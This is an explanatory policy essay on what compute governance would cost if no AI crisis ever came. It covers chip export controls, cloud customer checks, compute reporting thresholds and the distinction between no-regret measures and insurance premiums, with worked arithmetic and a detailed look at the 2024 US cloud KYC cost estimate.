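# What compute governance costs if it is never needed

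## Compute governance and the case in which it is never needed

Compute governance is the use of control over computer chips and data centres to monitor, limit or steer AI development. "Compute" means the processing power needed to train and run AI models. Governments already practise compute governance to a degree. The United States restricts which foreign buyers can get the best AI chips, and the European Union places extra duties on companies whose models took more than a set amount of compute to train.

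People who want more compute governance often defend it as insurance. If AI becomes dangerous, a government that knows where the chips are and can limit their use will have a way to respond. But insurance costs money even when nothing goes wrong, and compute governance likewise creates compliance work, reduces sales and takes away privacy. How large these burdens would be if the danger never arrived is a separate question from how likely the danger is.

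### Chips, data centres and rented computing

The chips are mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), which engineers first built to draw images on screens. Researchers began training neural networks on them in earnest around 2010, and the compute used to train notable AI systems then doubled roughly every six months. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) put the total growth at a factor of 350 million over thirteen years in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. The performance a dollar buys doubled only about every two years, so most of the growth came from companies buying more chips and linking them together.

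Training one of the most advanced models takes tens of thousands of these chips, wired together to work as one machine. They sit in a data centre, an industrial building that can cover several football fields and needs heavy cooling and its own large power supply. In early 2024, one such machine could draw as much electricity as tens of thousands of American households, and the building around it could cost several billion dollars. Companies use the machines for training and for inference, which means running the finished model to answer its users. One training run takes vastly more compute than one answer, but models give so many answers that inference uses most of the world's AI compute.

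Most AI developers own none of this hardware and instead rent it from cloud companies, which is called infrastructure as a service (IaaS). The customer sends instructions over the internet, and the cloud company's chips carry them out. Outside China, Amazon, Microsoft and Google dominate the business. The cloud company is a natural place to check who is using the chips, since it knows which account is using which ones. But the user and the chips can be in different countries, so a rule about shipping hardware may not affect the user.

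### Why governments reach for compute

A developer also needs data, algorithms and skilled people. Sastry and colleagues argue that compute is the easiest of these inputs to govern, and give four reasons.

Compute is detectable because a large building that uses a lot of electricity is hard to hide. It is excludable because whoever holds a chip can disconnect a user, and a chip busy with one job cannot do another at the same time. Data and algorithms are harder to restrict, since anyone with a copy can make more at almost no cost. In the 1970s, the US government tried and failed to restrict access to RSA, an encryption algorithm. Compute is also quantifiable. An inspector can count chips and look up their speed, whereas nobody has a good unit for talent. Finally, very few firms make it. When the survey appeared, Taiwan's TSMC manufactured the large majority of the most advanced AI chips,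 the Dutch firm ASML was the only maker of the lithography machines TSMC relied on, and Nvidia held over 90% of the market for data-centre GPU design. A rule that binds a handful of firms can therefore cover nearly the whole supply.

The argument has weaknesses, some of which its proponents point out themselves. Finding a data centre does not reveal what its chips are computing. Better algorithms keep lowering the amount of compute that a given ability requires, and some capable models already need little. *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* (Heim, Anderljung and Belfield, 2024) gives the example of AlphaFold 2, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, which took about a hundredth of the compute of a model like GPT-4. A limit low enough to catch a dangerous specialised model of that size would catch many harmless ones too. The paper calls compute governance a blunt tool in many uses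 and grants that "some things are better ungoverned." This bluntness matters to the cost because measures aimed at chips also affect people who use them for ordinary purposes.

### Four kinds of measure

Customer checks at cloud providers are modeled on the know-your-customer (KYC) rules that require banks to establish who their clients are. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a cloud version in which the provider verifies the identity of anyone seeking large amounts of compute, including who ultimately owns the company, who runs it and what it says the compute is for. Under one proposal, the provider would add up each customer's chip-hours and raise a warning as the total nears a legal limit, without looking at the customer's data or code. A customer can get around this by splitting the work among several providers. Providers can also watch usage for signs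 of misuse, but *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) warns that a dangerous job may not be large enough to stand out.

Developers take on reporting duties when they cross a compute threshold, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as an addition or multiplication. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk, and its developer must then assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. A 2023 American executive order set its threshold at 10^26 FLOP, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. It also required reports on any computing cluster capable of more than 10^20 operations a second. At full capacity, a cluster at that limit would take about twelve days to reach 10^26. Ansari observes that these regimes rely on figures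 that companies report themselves, with no independent technical means of checking them.

Under export controls, a seller needs a government licence to send certain chips to certain places or customers. American rules define the restricted chips by performance, partly using a measure called total processing performance (TPP), which officials can add up across a data centre. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Department of Commerce, grants or refuses the licences. Chips are harder to control after the first sale. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) traces how Nvidia's chips also reach buyers through server builders, a few large distributors and a network of small resellers scattered around the world. Nvidia is not liable for what a reseller does with a chip unless Nvidia knows that the reseller intends to divert it.

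That difficulty is the main reason for interest in tracking and on-chip mechanisms, which are built into a chip or its firmware and report on the chip or limit its use. The simplest mechanism checks a chip's location. A server at a known place sends the chip a message and times the reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, a quick reply shows that the chip is near the server. Avellar and Grunewald think this could be in use within about a year, at relatively low cost, although exporters and officials do not yet use it to verify exports. More ambitious designs would count a chip's operations and stop it at a set limit. Nvidia's H100 chip already contains counters that could do part of the job, but engineers added them for debugging, and Ansari judges them weak against tampering. He thinks on-chip metering still needs research, and cites an estimate of eighteen months to four years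 for development, plus four more years before enough of the new chips are in use. For now, estimates of what such devices would cost are mostly forecasts.

### What governments have done since 2022

On 7 October 2022 the United States barred the sale of the chips most relevant to AI to Chinese organisations, and restricted the equipment for making them. It revised the rules a year later. On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which contained the reporting thresholds described above. On 29 January 2024 the Department of Commerce proposed a know-your-customer (KYC) rule that would require American cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers.

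In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that sorted countries into tiers. The rule took effect on 13 January, with compliance generally due on 15 May, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025). The incoming Trump administration revoked the 2023 executive order in January. In May it announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule either, amid protests from industry and partner countries described in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

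The US government then loosened its policy further before tightening it. In January 2026 it began reviewing licence applications to sell Nvidia's H200 and equivalent chips to China case by case, instead of presuming it would refuse them (BIS, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*). In March it withdrew a draft rule that would have required American approval for AI chip exports anywhere in the world (Bloomberg Government, *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits*, 2026).

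The controls tightened on 19 November 2026, with an interim rule on data centres that rent advanced chips to companies based in China and other restricted countries. Until then, renting had largely escaped the controls. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley Rein, traces this to BIS advice from 2009, repeated in 2014, that providing computing power over a network did not fall under its export regulations. A Chinese company that could not buy a chip could therefore rent the same chip in a third country. The new rule also formally removed most of the AI Diffusion Rule.

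The status of the KYC proposal is less clear, but it is probably dormant, with no sign that the Commerce Department has adopted or formally dropped it. The U.S. Department of Commerce (2024) based the proposal on two executive orders, a 2021 order on malicious cyber activity and a 2023 order that President Trump later revoked. The 2021 order was probably still in force in mid-2025, since the Congressional Research Service (2025) reported that June that the administration had not revoked earlier cybersecurity orders. *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in AGORA's database of AI laws, lists the rule as proposed and not enacted, but is based on a copy from March 2025. *Tariffs, Trade Remedies, Export Controls Among Rules on DOC Docket*, a digest of the department's 2026 agenda by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, does not mention the proposal among pending,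 completed or withdrawn rules, though the digest is selective.

In December 2026, the measures in force include the American chip controls as amended since 2022, the remote-access rule and the European threshold. The cloud KYC rule is still a proposal, and the 2023 federal reporting duties no longer apply. Companies are therefore already paying some of the costs of compute governance, while other costs are estimates for rules that governments have only considered.

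### A future in which nothing happens

In the no-crisis case, compute governance measures are never needed for either a slowdown of AI or a misuse crisis. A slowdown is a decision by governments to hold back or halt the training of advanced models, which they could enforce only if they knew where the compute was and could restrict it. A misuse crisis occurs when someone uses AI, or tries to, to cause harm on a very large scale, for example by making a biological weapon.

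A measure can be "called on" even if no crisis reaches the news. If a would-be attacker gives up because a cloud company asks for proof of identity, the check has done its job, and that future does not count as a no-crisis case. A future counts only if it would have been free of crisis without the measures, because otherwise their greatest successes would be counted as waste.

Even in a world without an AI catastrophe, AI may still become very powerful, criminals still commit fraud with stolen accounts, and the United States and China remain rivals. The rivalry matters for export controls, which were not designed only to prevent such a catastrophe. BIS (2026) presents the remote-access rule as a national security measure to stop companies from circumventing existing restrictions on sensitive technology. If the controls serve that purpose, the benefit should be counted even when no catastrophe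 occurs.

In the no-crisis case, people can't know that a crisis will never come. Ten quiet years look the same whether or not a catastrophe follows, so companies keep checking customers and governments keep reviewing licences. The case is an assumption for calculating costs, and governments have to decide which measures to adopt before they can confirm it.

If compute governance is never needed, that does not show that paying for it was a mistake. Consider a house worth $400,000 with a one-in-a-thousand chance of burning down in a given year. The expected loss is $400. The owner pays $600 for full cover, and there is no fire. Buying the cover was still reasonable, because she could not have known in advance how the year would go, and the loss would have ruined her. Paying $40,000 for the same cover would have been foolish, even if the house had burned down and the policy had paid out. Likewise,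 the size of a possible catastrophe does not justify compute governance at any price.

Compute governance differs from fire insurance in a few ways. Insurers can work out a fair price from long records of fires, but no such record exists for AI crises. An insurer also pays after the loss, while compute governance is supposed to prevent or contain it, which makes it more like a sprinkler system than an insurance policy. Finally, a homeowner pays for her own protection, whereas the costs of compute governance are spread over parties who did not all choose it.

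### Who pays

Cloud firms pay for the staff and systems that check customers, and may lose some of those customers to rivals that check less. Chipmakers lose sales to export controls and would bear the engineering cost of tracking features. Academic and start-up researchers have to do the paperwork if a threshold is low enough to cover them. Customers hand over personal details and sometimes commercial secrets, which someone may later leak or steal; Sastry and colleagues list both dangers among the risks of compute governance. Partner states depend on decisions in Washington for access to a basic industrial input. Taxpayers fund BIS, for which the Trump administration has requested $450 million in fiscal year 2027. That sum covers all of the bureau's work, not only AI chips.

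If advocates of AI safety spend years urging governments to prepare for an emergency and none arrives, they lose credibility. Officials and the public may listen less closely to their next warning, even if the earlier advice was sound at the time.

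## How to tell a no-regret measure from an insurance premium

There are two ways to defend the cost of guarding against a danger that may never come. The first is to argue that the protection is worth its price, as fire insurance is for a homeowner. The second is to argue that the measure would pay for itself even without the danger, so nobody will regret adopting it. If the danger never comes, insurance has still cost its premium, while a no-regret measure has cost nothing on balance. Advocates often call a policy "no-regret" when they mean only that it is cheap for what it protects.

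### The term in climate policy

"No-regret" has had a fairly exact meaning in climate policy since the 1990s. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research for governments, defined a no-regrets policy in the glossary of its 2001 report on limiting emissions (*Working Group III*) as one that would bring net social benefits whether or not the climate changes. Its benefits, such as lower energy bills and cleaner local air, must at least equal its costs to society, not counting avoided climate damage. The IPCC had used the same test in its previous assessment.

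Excluding climate benefits makes the test strict. Insulating a house saves fuel, makes the air cleaner and slows climate change a little, but only the first two benefits count. The test is meant to be just as strict about costs. According to the IPCC's *No Regrets Options*, also from 2001, the sum should in principle include every effect on outsiders as well as on the people who pay. Most costing studies had left out some of the external costs and some of the costs of putting the policy into effect. The IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* made the same criticism in 2007. Many measures labelled no-regret had therefore never passed the full test.

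Economists also asked why no-regret measures should exist at all, since people should already have bought insulation if it pays for itself. The IPCC answered in 2001 that their existence depends on how efficient the economy is to begin with. If an economy already uses its resources as well as it can, any cut in emissions means giving up something else. If it has poor information, weak competition or badly designed taxes, a policy that corrects the fault can cut emissions and save money together. Engineers' models mostly assumed such faults and economists' models mostly assumed none, which accounted for much of the disagreement over cost.

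A Canadian example in the IPCC's *National and Regional Cost Studies Assuming Large Potentials for Efficiency Gains* shows the size of the effect. Researchers used one model to estimate what it would cost Canada to meet its target under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty. They estimated a cost of $20 billion when the model's database left out a set of energy-efficiency measures and a gain of $26 billion when it included them.

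Sceptics replied that such gains were partly an illusion, for reasons listed in the same IPCC survey. Finding and arranging the better technology takes time and money. New equipment may break down or give worse service. People may respond to cheaper energy by using more of it, which economists call the rebound effect. Some estimates of savings also leave out things people value, such as the flexibility a commuter may lose by switching from a car to a train. The IPCC thought these problems reduced the potential gains but did not eliminate them, and its *Global, Regional, and National Costs and Ancillary Benefits* reports agreement that some measures have negative costs.

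Anyone who calls a compute measure no-regret should be able to explain what has stopped companies from adopting it already. If checking customers saves a cloud company more in fraud than the checks cost, the company has a good reason to run them without a government order. A legal duty adds ordinary benefits only where something holds companies back. For example, the victims of the fraud may be other people, or a company that checks alone may lose impatient customers to a rival.

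### Leaking pipes, wide drains and empty land

Governments also use the idea when they adapt to climate change. The standard example is fixing leaking water pipes. *Investment Decision Making Under Deep Uncertainty*, a World Bank paper (Hallegatte, Shah and colleagues, 2012), observes that this is almost always a good investment however the climate changes. The city saves the money it was spending to pump water that leaked away, and it has more water available if droughts become more common. Some work on adaptation uses a stricter definition, under which a no-regret action must bring net benefits in every future that planners consider.

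A low-regret action may lose money if the feared harm never happens. ClimateXChange's *Examples of ‘no-regret’, ‘low-regret’ and ‘win-win’ adaptation actions*, a briefing for the Scottish Government, describes low-regret actions as relatively cheap, with relatively large benefits in the climates that forecasters expect. It reserves "no-regret" for actions that are cost-effective now and avoid hard trade-offs with other policy aims. In compute governance, a customer check that saves money might still fail the trade-off condition if people have to give up a good deal of privacy.

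Some measures are attractive because a government can undo them. *Strategies to adapt to an uncertain climate change* (2008) recommends reversible options alongside no-regret ones, and Hallegatte and colleagues illustrate reversibility with land that might flood. A city that bans building there can lift the ban almost overnight if the land turns out to be safe, whereas a city that allows building and then discovers the danger must either move people out or pay for flood defences. In the meantime, though, the ban leaves the city without houses and businesses that might have done well.

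Safety margins are for things that are hard to change later. Water managers in Copenhagen design new drains for 70% more runoff than they see today, to allow for population growth and possibly more frequent heavy rain. Nobody calculated the 70% precisely, but Hallegatte and colleagues defend it because a bigger pipe adds little to the cost of a new drain, while digging up a street to replace a pipe that is too small is expensive.

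Compute measures vary along the same lines. A government can repeal a duty to check customers, although companies will not recover what they spent setting up the checks. But it cannot remove a lock built into a chip already in a data centre. For the same reason, the safety-margin argument suits on-chip mechanisms best. If chips may one day need tamper-resistant counters, designers can add them to the next generation far more easily than anyone could fit them to existing chips. The argument holds only if adding them is cheap, as it is with drains.

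Hallegatte and colleagues also discuss "real options", a method that puts a value on being able to act later. Suppose a government buys an empty plot so that private developers cannot build on it. The purchase brings no immediate benefit, and an ordinary cost-benefit analysis would count it as a loss. But the government can use the land in ten years if it needs to, and that option is worth something today. Much of the case for compute governance is similar, since it would keep open the option of slowing AI down. If no crisis comes, nobody uses that option, and its cost is part of the premium.

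### When a no-regret measure loses money

The best test of a supposed no-regret measure is the US Weatherization Assistance Program, a federal scheme that has paid for insulation, new furnaces and draught-proofing in low-income families' homes since 1976. An auditor inspects each house and enters the details into a computer model, which estimates how much energy each improvement would save. The programme pays only for improvements that should return at least a dollar in savings for every dollar of labour and materials, so on paper all of them are no-regret.

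*Do Energy Efficiency Investments Deliver?* (Fowlie, Greenstone and Wolfram, 2018) checked the model against energy bills from about 30,000 Michigan households. The researchers could not bar eligible families from a federal programme, so they randomly chose about a quarter of the households and encouraged them to apply. Field staff made almost 7,000 visits, phoned people and helped them with the paperwork. Participation rose from less than 1% to about 6%. Because the choice was random, the researchers could attribute the difference in energy use between the two groups to the extra homes that took part.

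The improvements cut monthly energy use by about 20% in the homes that joined because of the encouragement. That saved about $233 a year, compared with the $653 projected by the model. Over an expected life of sixteen years, the savings had a present value of roughly $2,350, against an upfront cost of $4,585. Even with a low discount rate and a twenty-year life, they covered only about three quarters of the cost.

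Fowlie and colleagues think the model most likely overstates the savings. It had also overestimated how much gas the homes were using before the work began, by more than 25%. Rebound did not explain the shortfall. Surveyors took thermometers into a sample of homes and could not establish that the improved homes were any warmer. The researchers add that the industry does not routinely check results afterwards, and that contractors face no penalty when the savings fall short.

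The programme also had hidden costs. The application was so burdensome that the campaign spent more than $1,000 for each additional home it brought in, and the $4,585 excludes both that spending and the programme's overheads. Claims about hidden benefits can be just as unreliable. A Department of Energy evaluation valued the deaths avoided by the typical job at nearly $5,000, which would have more than closed the gap. Fowlie and colleagues traced the figure to a survey question about whether anyone had needed medical attention because the home was too hot or cold, and to a series of assumptions used to estimate deaths from the answers.

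The trial covered poor households in one state during a hurried, stimulus-funded expansion of the programme, so other programmes may do better. But Fowlie and colleagues cite a separate study of energy-efficiency work, by Allcott and Greenstone, in which gas savings were only 29% of those predicted. These figures can't be applied to data centres, but they suggest treating a no-regret claim with suspicion when it rests on projected benefits that nobody has measured. Most of the projected benefits of compute governance are unmeasured.

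The weatherisation work also did badly as insurance. Fowlie and colleagues found that it cost about $200 to avoid a ton of carbon dioxide, while the US government then valued the damage from a ton at about $38. A measure that fails the no-regret test may still be a good buy as protection, but someone has to show that separately.

### The arithmetic

The two claims are easier to compare with some algebra. Let C be the cost of a measure and B the benefits it brings whether or not there is a crisis. Let p be the chance, over the period that C and B cover, that a crisis makes the measure necessary. Let L be the loss from such a crisis if nobody has adopted the measure, and e the share of that loss the measure would avert.

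The premium is C − B. A measure is strictly no-regret if B is at least as large as C.

To decide whether insurance is worth buying, compare the expected losses. Without the measure, the expected loss is p × L. With it, society pays C − B for certain and still faces the part of the loss that the measure does not avert, so the expected loss is C − B + p × (1 − e) × L. The measure is worth buying when the second sum is smaller, which simplifies to:

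p × e × L > C − B

If B exceeds C, the right-hand side is negative and the condition holds whatever p is. The main political attraction of a no-regret claim is that people who disagree completely about the danger of AI can still support the measure, because they don't have to estimate p, e and L as they would for an insurance claim.

In this invented example, a measure costs $2 billion and brings $0.5 billion in ordinary benefits, so the premium is $1.5 billion. A crisis would cost $1,000 billion, and the measure would avert a tenth of that, or $100 billion. The table below shows the regret for each choice in each future, meaning how much worse its outcome is than that of the better choice.

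| | A crisis comes | No crisis comes |
|---|---|---|
| The government adopts the measure | 0 | 1.5 |
| The government refuses it | 98.5 | 0 |

If the government adopts the measure and the crisis never comes, it has wasted 1.5. If it refuses and the crisis comes, it has saved 1.5 but lost 100, which leaves it 98.5 worse off than if it had adopted the measure. The measure is therefore worth buying only if the chance of the crisis is above 1.5 divided by 100, or 1.5%.

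The two claims are vulnerable to different errors. Suppose B had been forecast at 2.2, which would make the measure no-regret, but only 30% of those benefits arrived, about the share of projected energy savings that the Michigan homes achieved. B would then be 0.66 and the no-regret claim would be false. The insurance claim would hardly weaken, because the break-even chance would still be only 1.34%. The insurance claim is much more sensitive to e. If the measure averts a hundredth of the loss instead of a tenth, perhaps because determined people can get around it, the break-even chance in the original example rises from 1.5% to 15%.

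The formula also treats a 10% chance of losing $10 as no worse than the certain loss of $1. Most people do not feel that way about very large losses. The homeowner's fire policy would fail the test, although it was a sensible purchase. Hallegatte and colleagues point out that protection is worth more once this aversion to risk is counted. A society that dreads a catastrophe could reasonably adopt the measure in the example at a probability somewhat below 1.5%.

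A larger difficulty is that p and L may be little better than guesses. Hallegatte and colleagues illustrate this with a proposal to protect New Orleans from the strongest category of hurricane. They first assume a construction cost of $20 billion and a 1-in-500 chance of such a storm each year. The expected benefit is $1.3 billion if future benefits are discounted at 7% a year, or $6 billion at 3%, so the project looks like a clear mistake. They then suppose that climate change makes such floods more frequent, that insurers' figures understate the damage, and that losses hurt more when they fall on people who are already poor. The expected benefit can then exceed $140 billion. Under less favourable but still defensible assumptions, it is $0.6 billion.

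The premium is easier to study than p or L, since companies can report their compliance spending and economists can estimate lost sales. It therefore makes sense to calculate C − B first, then use a stated guess for e × L to convert it into a break-even probability. People can then judge whether a crisis is more likely than that without settling on an exact probability.

### Choosing without probabilities

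Some people would leave p out when nobody can estimate it. Under the minimax regret rule, a decision-maker picks the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. In the table, the largest regret is 1.5 from adopting the measure and 98.5 from refusing it, so the rule favours adoption.

There is some sense in this, because governments have to make decisions before anyone knows the odds, and it is reasonable to worry most about the mistake that would hurt most. But leaving out p amounts to assuming a 50% chance of a crisis when there are two options and two futures, as here. Minimax regret then favours adoption whenever C − B is less than half of e × L, which is the same threshold the expected-loss formula gives when p is 50%. In the invented example, any premium up to $50 billion would pass.

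This problem gets worse as L grows, because minimax regret can justify almost any precaution if the imagined loss is large enough. Suppose the crisis would cost $100 trillion, close to a year of the world's economic output, and the measure would still avert a tenth of that loss. The rule would then justify a premium of nearly $5 trillion, even if the real chance of a crisis were one in a million and the expected benefit only $10 million.

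The rule can also justify refusing the measure. A critic might add a column to the table for a future in which a government uses its control over compute to suppress its opponents, at a cost of $2 trillion. The largest regret from adopting the measure would then be far above 98.5, and the rule would favour refusal even though no new evidence had come in. The result therefore depends heavily on who draws up the list of futures.

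Putting probabilities back in helps but does not fully solve the problem. Hallegatte and colleagues cite work by the economist Martin Weitzman on climate damage in which extreme outcomes are unlikely but still too probable to ignore. An ordinary cost-benefit analysis based on that assumption suggests that the world should stop all greenhouse gas emissions at once. Hallegatte and colleagues accept that choices under deep uncertainty may be unavoidably sensitive to poorly understood worst cases. They want experts and the people affected to discuss openly which of those cases to plan for and which risks to accept. That seems reasonable, although it means giving up hope of settling the matter with a formula.

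In the no-crisis case, p is zero by assumption, so none of these difficulties arises and only the premium, C − B, remains. The ordinary benefits, B, need a separate estimate. Three errors are common in estimating the cost, C: counting transfers of money as costs, attributing to AI safety the cost of rules that would exist without it, and overlooking how long the costs continue.

### Transfers and real costs

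A transfer moves money from one party to another without using anything up. If a cloud company pays a fine, the treasury gains what the company loses. If the company hires twenty people to check customers, society loses the other work they would have done. Only the hiring is a cost to society, even if the company spends the same amount on both.

Fowlie and colleagues' study of weatherisation shows how much this can change a result. Part of every energy bill pays for pipes and power lines, which cost the same however much energy a household uses. When a family uses less energy, it pays less towards them and the utility recovers the money from other customers, so that part of the saving is a transfer. When the researchers counted the full bill savings and the benefits of lower emissions, the work returned 0.1% a year. When they valued the energy at what it cost to supply, the return fell to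 −7.8%.

Lost chip sales also have to be counted carefully. A chip might sell for $30,000 and cost $10,000 to make. If an export control blocks the sale and no other buyer appears, the maker loses $20,000 in profit, because it saves the $10,000 it would have spent making the chip. If another customer buys the chip at the same price, the maker loses nothing. The blocked buyer may also lose, if the chip was worth more to it than the price.

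If a foreign competitor makes the sale instead, the lost profit is a cost to the United States, but for the world as a whole it is mostly a transfer from one company to another. Either way of counting is legitimate, but an estimate is hard to interpret if it doesn't state which one it uses. Transfers also matter a great deal to the people who lose from them, and it is fair to report them as long as they are not added to the real costs.

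### Costs that would exist anyway

If the United States would have imposed an export control solely because of its rivalry with China, the control's cost is not part of the insurance premium for AI safety. The premium includes only the cost of what the safety motive adds, such as a stricter limit or an extra reporting duty.

Climate policy has a similar principle. In the glossary of the IPCC's *AR6 WGIII Annex I*, an emission cut is "additional" only if it would not have happened without the policy. The principle applies to benefits as well as costs. A carbon tax can raise money that lets a government reduce a more harmful tax, and supporters have counted that gain as a benefit of the carbon tax. The IPCC reports the objection that the government should have fixed the harmful tax anyway, so the gain should not be credited to climate policy. Likewise, someone who leaves the cost of an export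 control out of the premium because rivalry with China would have led to the control anyway must also leave out any national security benefit it brings.

Nobody can observe what Washington would have done with only one of its motives. Officials seldom separate their reasons, and an advocate who wants the premium to look small can always claim that a rule was coming anyway. Either the safety motive or the rivalry might also have been enough on its own. In that case, removing just one of them would not have changed the rule, so its cost is attributed to neither, although companies still pay it. An estimate should therefore give both the full cost of a rule and the share it attributes to AI safety, with a range for that share where the motives are mixed.

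### Costs that come back every year

A company pays once to set up a system for checking customers, and then pays every year to run it. The measure in the invented example might cost $200 million a year and bring in $50 million a year of ordinary benefits. Over ten years, before discounting, it costs $2 billion and returns $0.5 billion, which leaves a premium of $1.5 billion. If the rule stays in force for thirty years, the premium is $4.5 billion. The thirty-year figure may well be more realistic, because compliance rules tend to outlast the concerns that led to them.

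The usual practice is to discount later payments, because money not spent until 2050 can earn a return in the meantime. At 3% a year the thirty-year premium is worth about $2.9 billion today, and at 7% about $1.9 billion. Hallegatte and colleagues say US regulations use these two rates, and note that the choice between them is partly ethical.

The chance of a crisis must cover the same period as the cost. Before discounting, the ten-year premium breaks even at a 1.5% chance of a crisis within ten years, and the thirty-year premium at 4.5% within thirty. Both work out at about 0.15% a year, so keeping the measure in place for longer does not in itself make the insurance a worse buy. Comparing thirty years of costs with the chance of a crisis in the next ten makes the measure look three times as expensive as it is. Comparing one year's cost with the risk over a century makes it look about a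 hundredth as expensive as it is.

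## What customer checks cost cloud providers

The cost of customer checks is easier to study than that of most compute governance measures, because the US government published an estimate when it proposed them for cloud companies in January 2024. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) estimates the cost at $270,672 to $171.7 million a year. Most of the spread comes from uncertainty about how many firms and customers the rule would cover. The industry thought that even the highest figure was far too low.

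### What the proposal would require

The rule would apply to every American company that rents out or resells processing, storage or networks on which customers can run their own software, even as a free trial. BIS also intended it to cover proxy services and content delivery networks, which keep copies of websites close to their readers so that pages load faster. The rule would not apply to foreign subsidiaries of American companies. American providers could supply foreign resellers only if those resellers checked their customers to the same standard.

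Each provider would have to write a customer identification programme, a document describing how it finds out who its customers are. It would have to collect at least each customer's name, address, means and source of payment, email addresses, telephone numbers and the IP addresses from which the customer uses the account. For a company, it would need the same details for each beneficial owner, meaning anyone who owns at least 25% of the company or has substantial control over it. BIS decided against asking for national identification numbers because it thought this would be unnecessary and too burdensome.

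The provider would collect these details from everyone but verify them only for foreign customers and foreign owners. It could inspect documents, use other methods, or do both, as long as it formed a reasonable belief about who the customer was. Its programme would have to include rules for when to refuse, monitor more closely or close the account of someone it could not verify. It would keep the records for two years after the customer closed or last used the account.

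Providers would also have to tell the government when they knew, or had good reason to believe, that a transaction with a foreign customer could allow that customer to train a large AI model capable of helping with cyberattacks. The report would identify the customer and state that the training run existed. BIS left the technical definition of such a model for later, saying only that the definition might include the amount of compute used in training.

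Once a year, the provider would certify that it had reviewed its programme and updated it for new services and threats. It would also state how often it had failed to verify a foreign customer and record how it resolved each case. A provider with a good enough alternative programme for preventing abuse could apply for an exemption from the identity checks.

### How the government reached its range

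BIS based its estimate of the rule's cost almost entirely on staff time. It assumed that an operations manager costs $118 an hour and a lawyer $157, each double the average wage to allow for benefits and overheads. It then estimated the hours each task would take and multiplied by the number of firms.

The low estimate starts from a core group of 25 cloud providers. The high estimate adds all 1,812 American firms that the Census Bureau classes as telecommunications resellers, for a total of 1,837. BIS included all the resellers because it had no data on how many sold cloud services, though it did not think most of them did.

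Each check takes 20 minutes of a manager's time and costs about $39. In the low estimate, 20 of the 25 firms each check 100 new accounts a year, and BIS assumes the other five already have a suitable programme. In the high estimate, all 1,837 firms check 1,000 new accounts each. The number of checks ranges from 2,000 to more than 1.8 million a year. The table shows the annual cost of each task, with one-off costs spread over ten years at a discount rate of 7%.

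| Task | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Learning about the rule | $3,000 | $0.4 million |
| Writing a programme | $25,000 | $2.3 million |
| Checking new customers | $78,000 | $71.5 million |
| Updating the programme | $97,000 | $72.8 million |
| Certifying it every year | $35,000 | $6.6 million |
| Teaching foreign resellers about the rule | $13,000 | $2.9 million |
| Handling reports from resellers and on AI training | $26,000 | $15.2 million |
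| Total | $277,000 | $171.7 million |

The published range starts slightly lower, at $270,672, because BIS took its low figure from a second calculation at a 3% discount rate and its high figure from the one at 7%. The discount rate has little effect on the result because most of the costs recur every year.

Checking customers and updating the programme together make up 84% of the high estimate. Updating means revising the provider's procedures as its business and the threats change, not rechecking the same customers. BIS assumed that this could happen three times a year, each time taking two weeks of a manager's time and three days of a lawyer's. The three revisions would cost each firm $39,624 a year, slightly more than it would spend on 1,000 checks. If every firm made only one revision a year, the high estimate would fall by $48.5 million.

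Most of the difference between the two totals comes from the number of firms rather than the cost per firm. The high estimate has about 92 times as many firms carrying out most of the tasks, while each firm spends less than seven times as much.

The high estimate may overstate the cost because it includes many telecommunications resellers that the rule would probably never affect. It also assumes that every firm writes its own programme, although an American reseller could adopt its supplier's programme and some providers would get exemptions.

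Other assumptions push the figure down. BIS counted only new accounts, although providers would also have to collect details from existing customers. It included no software costs, and it left out foreign resellers' spending on their own programmes because that would fall outside the United States. An average of 1,000 accounts may be too high for a small reseller, but it is surely much too low for the four companies that BIS says dominate the market. If one of them opened a million foreign accounts a year, checking them at $39 each would cost $39 million.

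The errors may partly cancel out, but the actual cost could still exceed $171.7 million. BIS also said it lacked the data to estimate the rule's benefits in dollars, so its figures give the cost of the checks but not the premium.

### The industry's reply

The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024) asked the government to withdraw the proposal. Its members include cloud providers, data centres, web hosts and domain registries, most of them small or medium-sized. They would have had to pay for the checks, so the coalition had an interest in making the cost look high.

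A well-known figure for the cost of a check comes from a 2022 Fenergo survey of global banks, which found that they spent between $500 and $4,500 on each KYC review and took between 31 and 210 days to complete it. The government's estimate of $39 looks very low by comparison. But Fenergo sells KYC software to banks, so it has an interest in showing that the work is slow and expensive.

Bank reviews are also a poor match for most of the checks in the proposal. Opening an ordinary current account doesn't take a month, so prices and delays like these probably describe large corporate clients. According to the coalition, almost all the banks surveyed had between 500 and 3,000 staff working on KYC, and most carried out between 2,000 and 4,000 reviews a month. Within those ranges, even a bank with the fewest staff and the most reviews would complete only eight per employee each month. Part of that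 time goes on looking for money laundering, for example by asking where a client's wealth came from, whereas a cloud provider would need only a reasonable belief about who its customer was.

The comparison works better when the customer is a company. The provider would then have to identify everyone who owned a quarter of it and keep that information up to date. The coalition says that cloud providers rarely ask for these details now, and that many companies treat them as commercially sensitive. Such a check could easily take days, so an average of 20 minutes looks far too short if many customers are companies.

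The coalition's estimate of set-up costs is harder to dismiss. Sign-up pages built to take payments cannot check a passport or compare it with a live photograph, so a provider would have to hire an identity-verification company, connect that company's service to the sign-up process and store the results securely. One coalition member estimated that a smaller firm would need at least a year of engineering work and more than $1 million. BIS had allowed $9,440 for writing a programme and nothing for building the systems.

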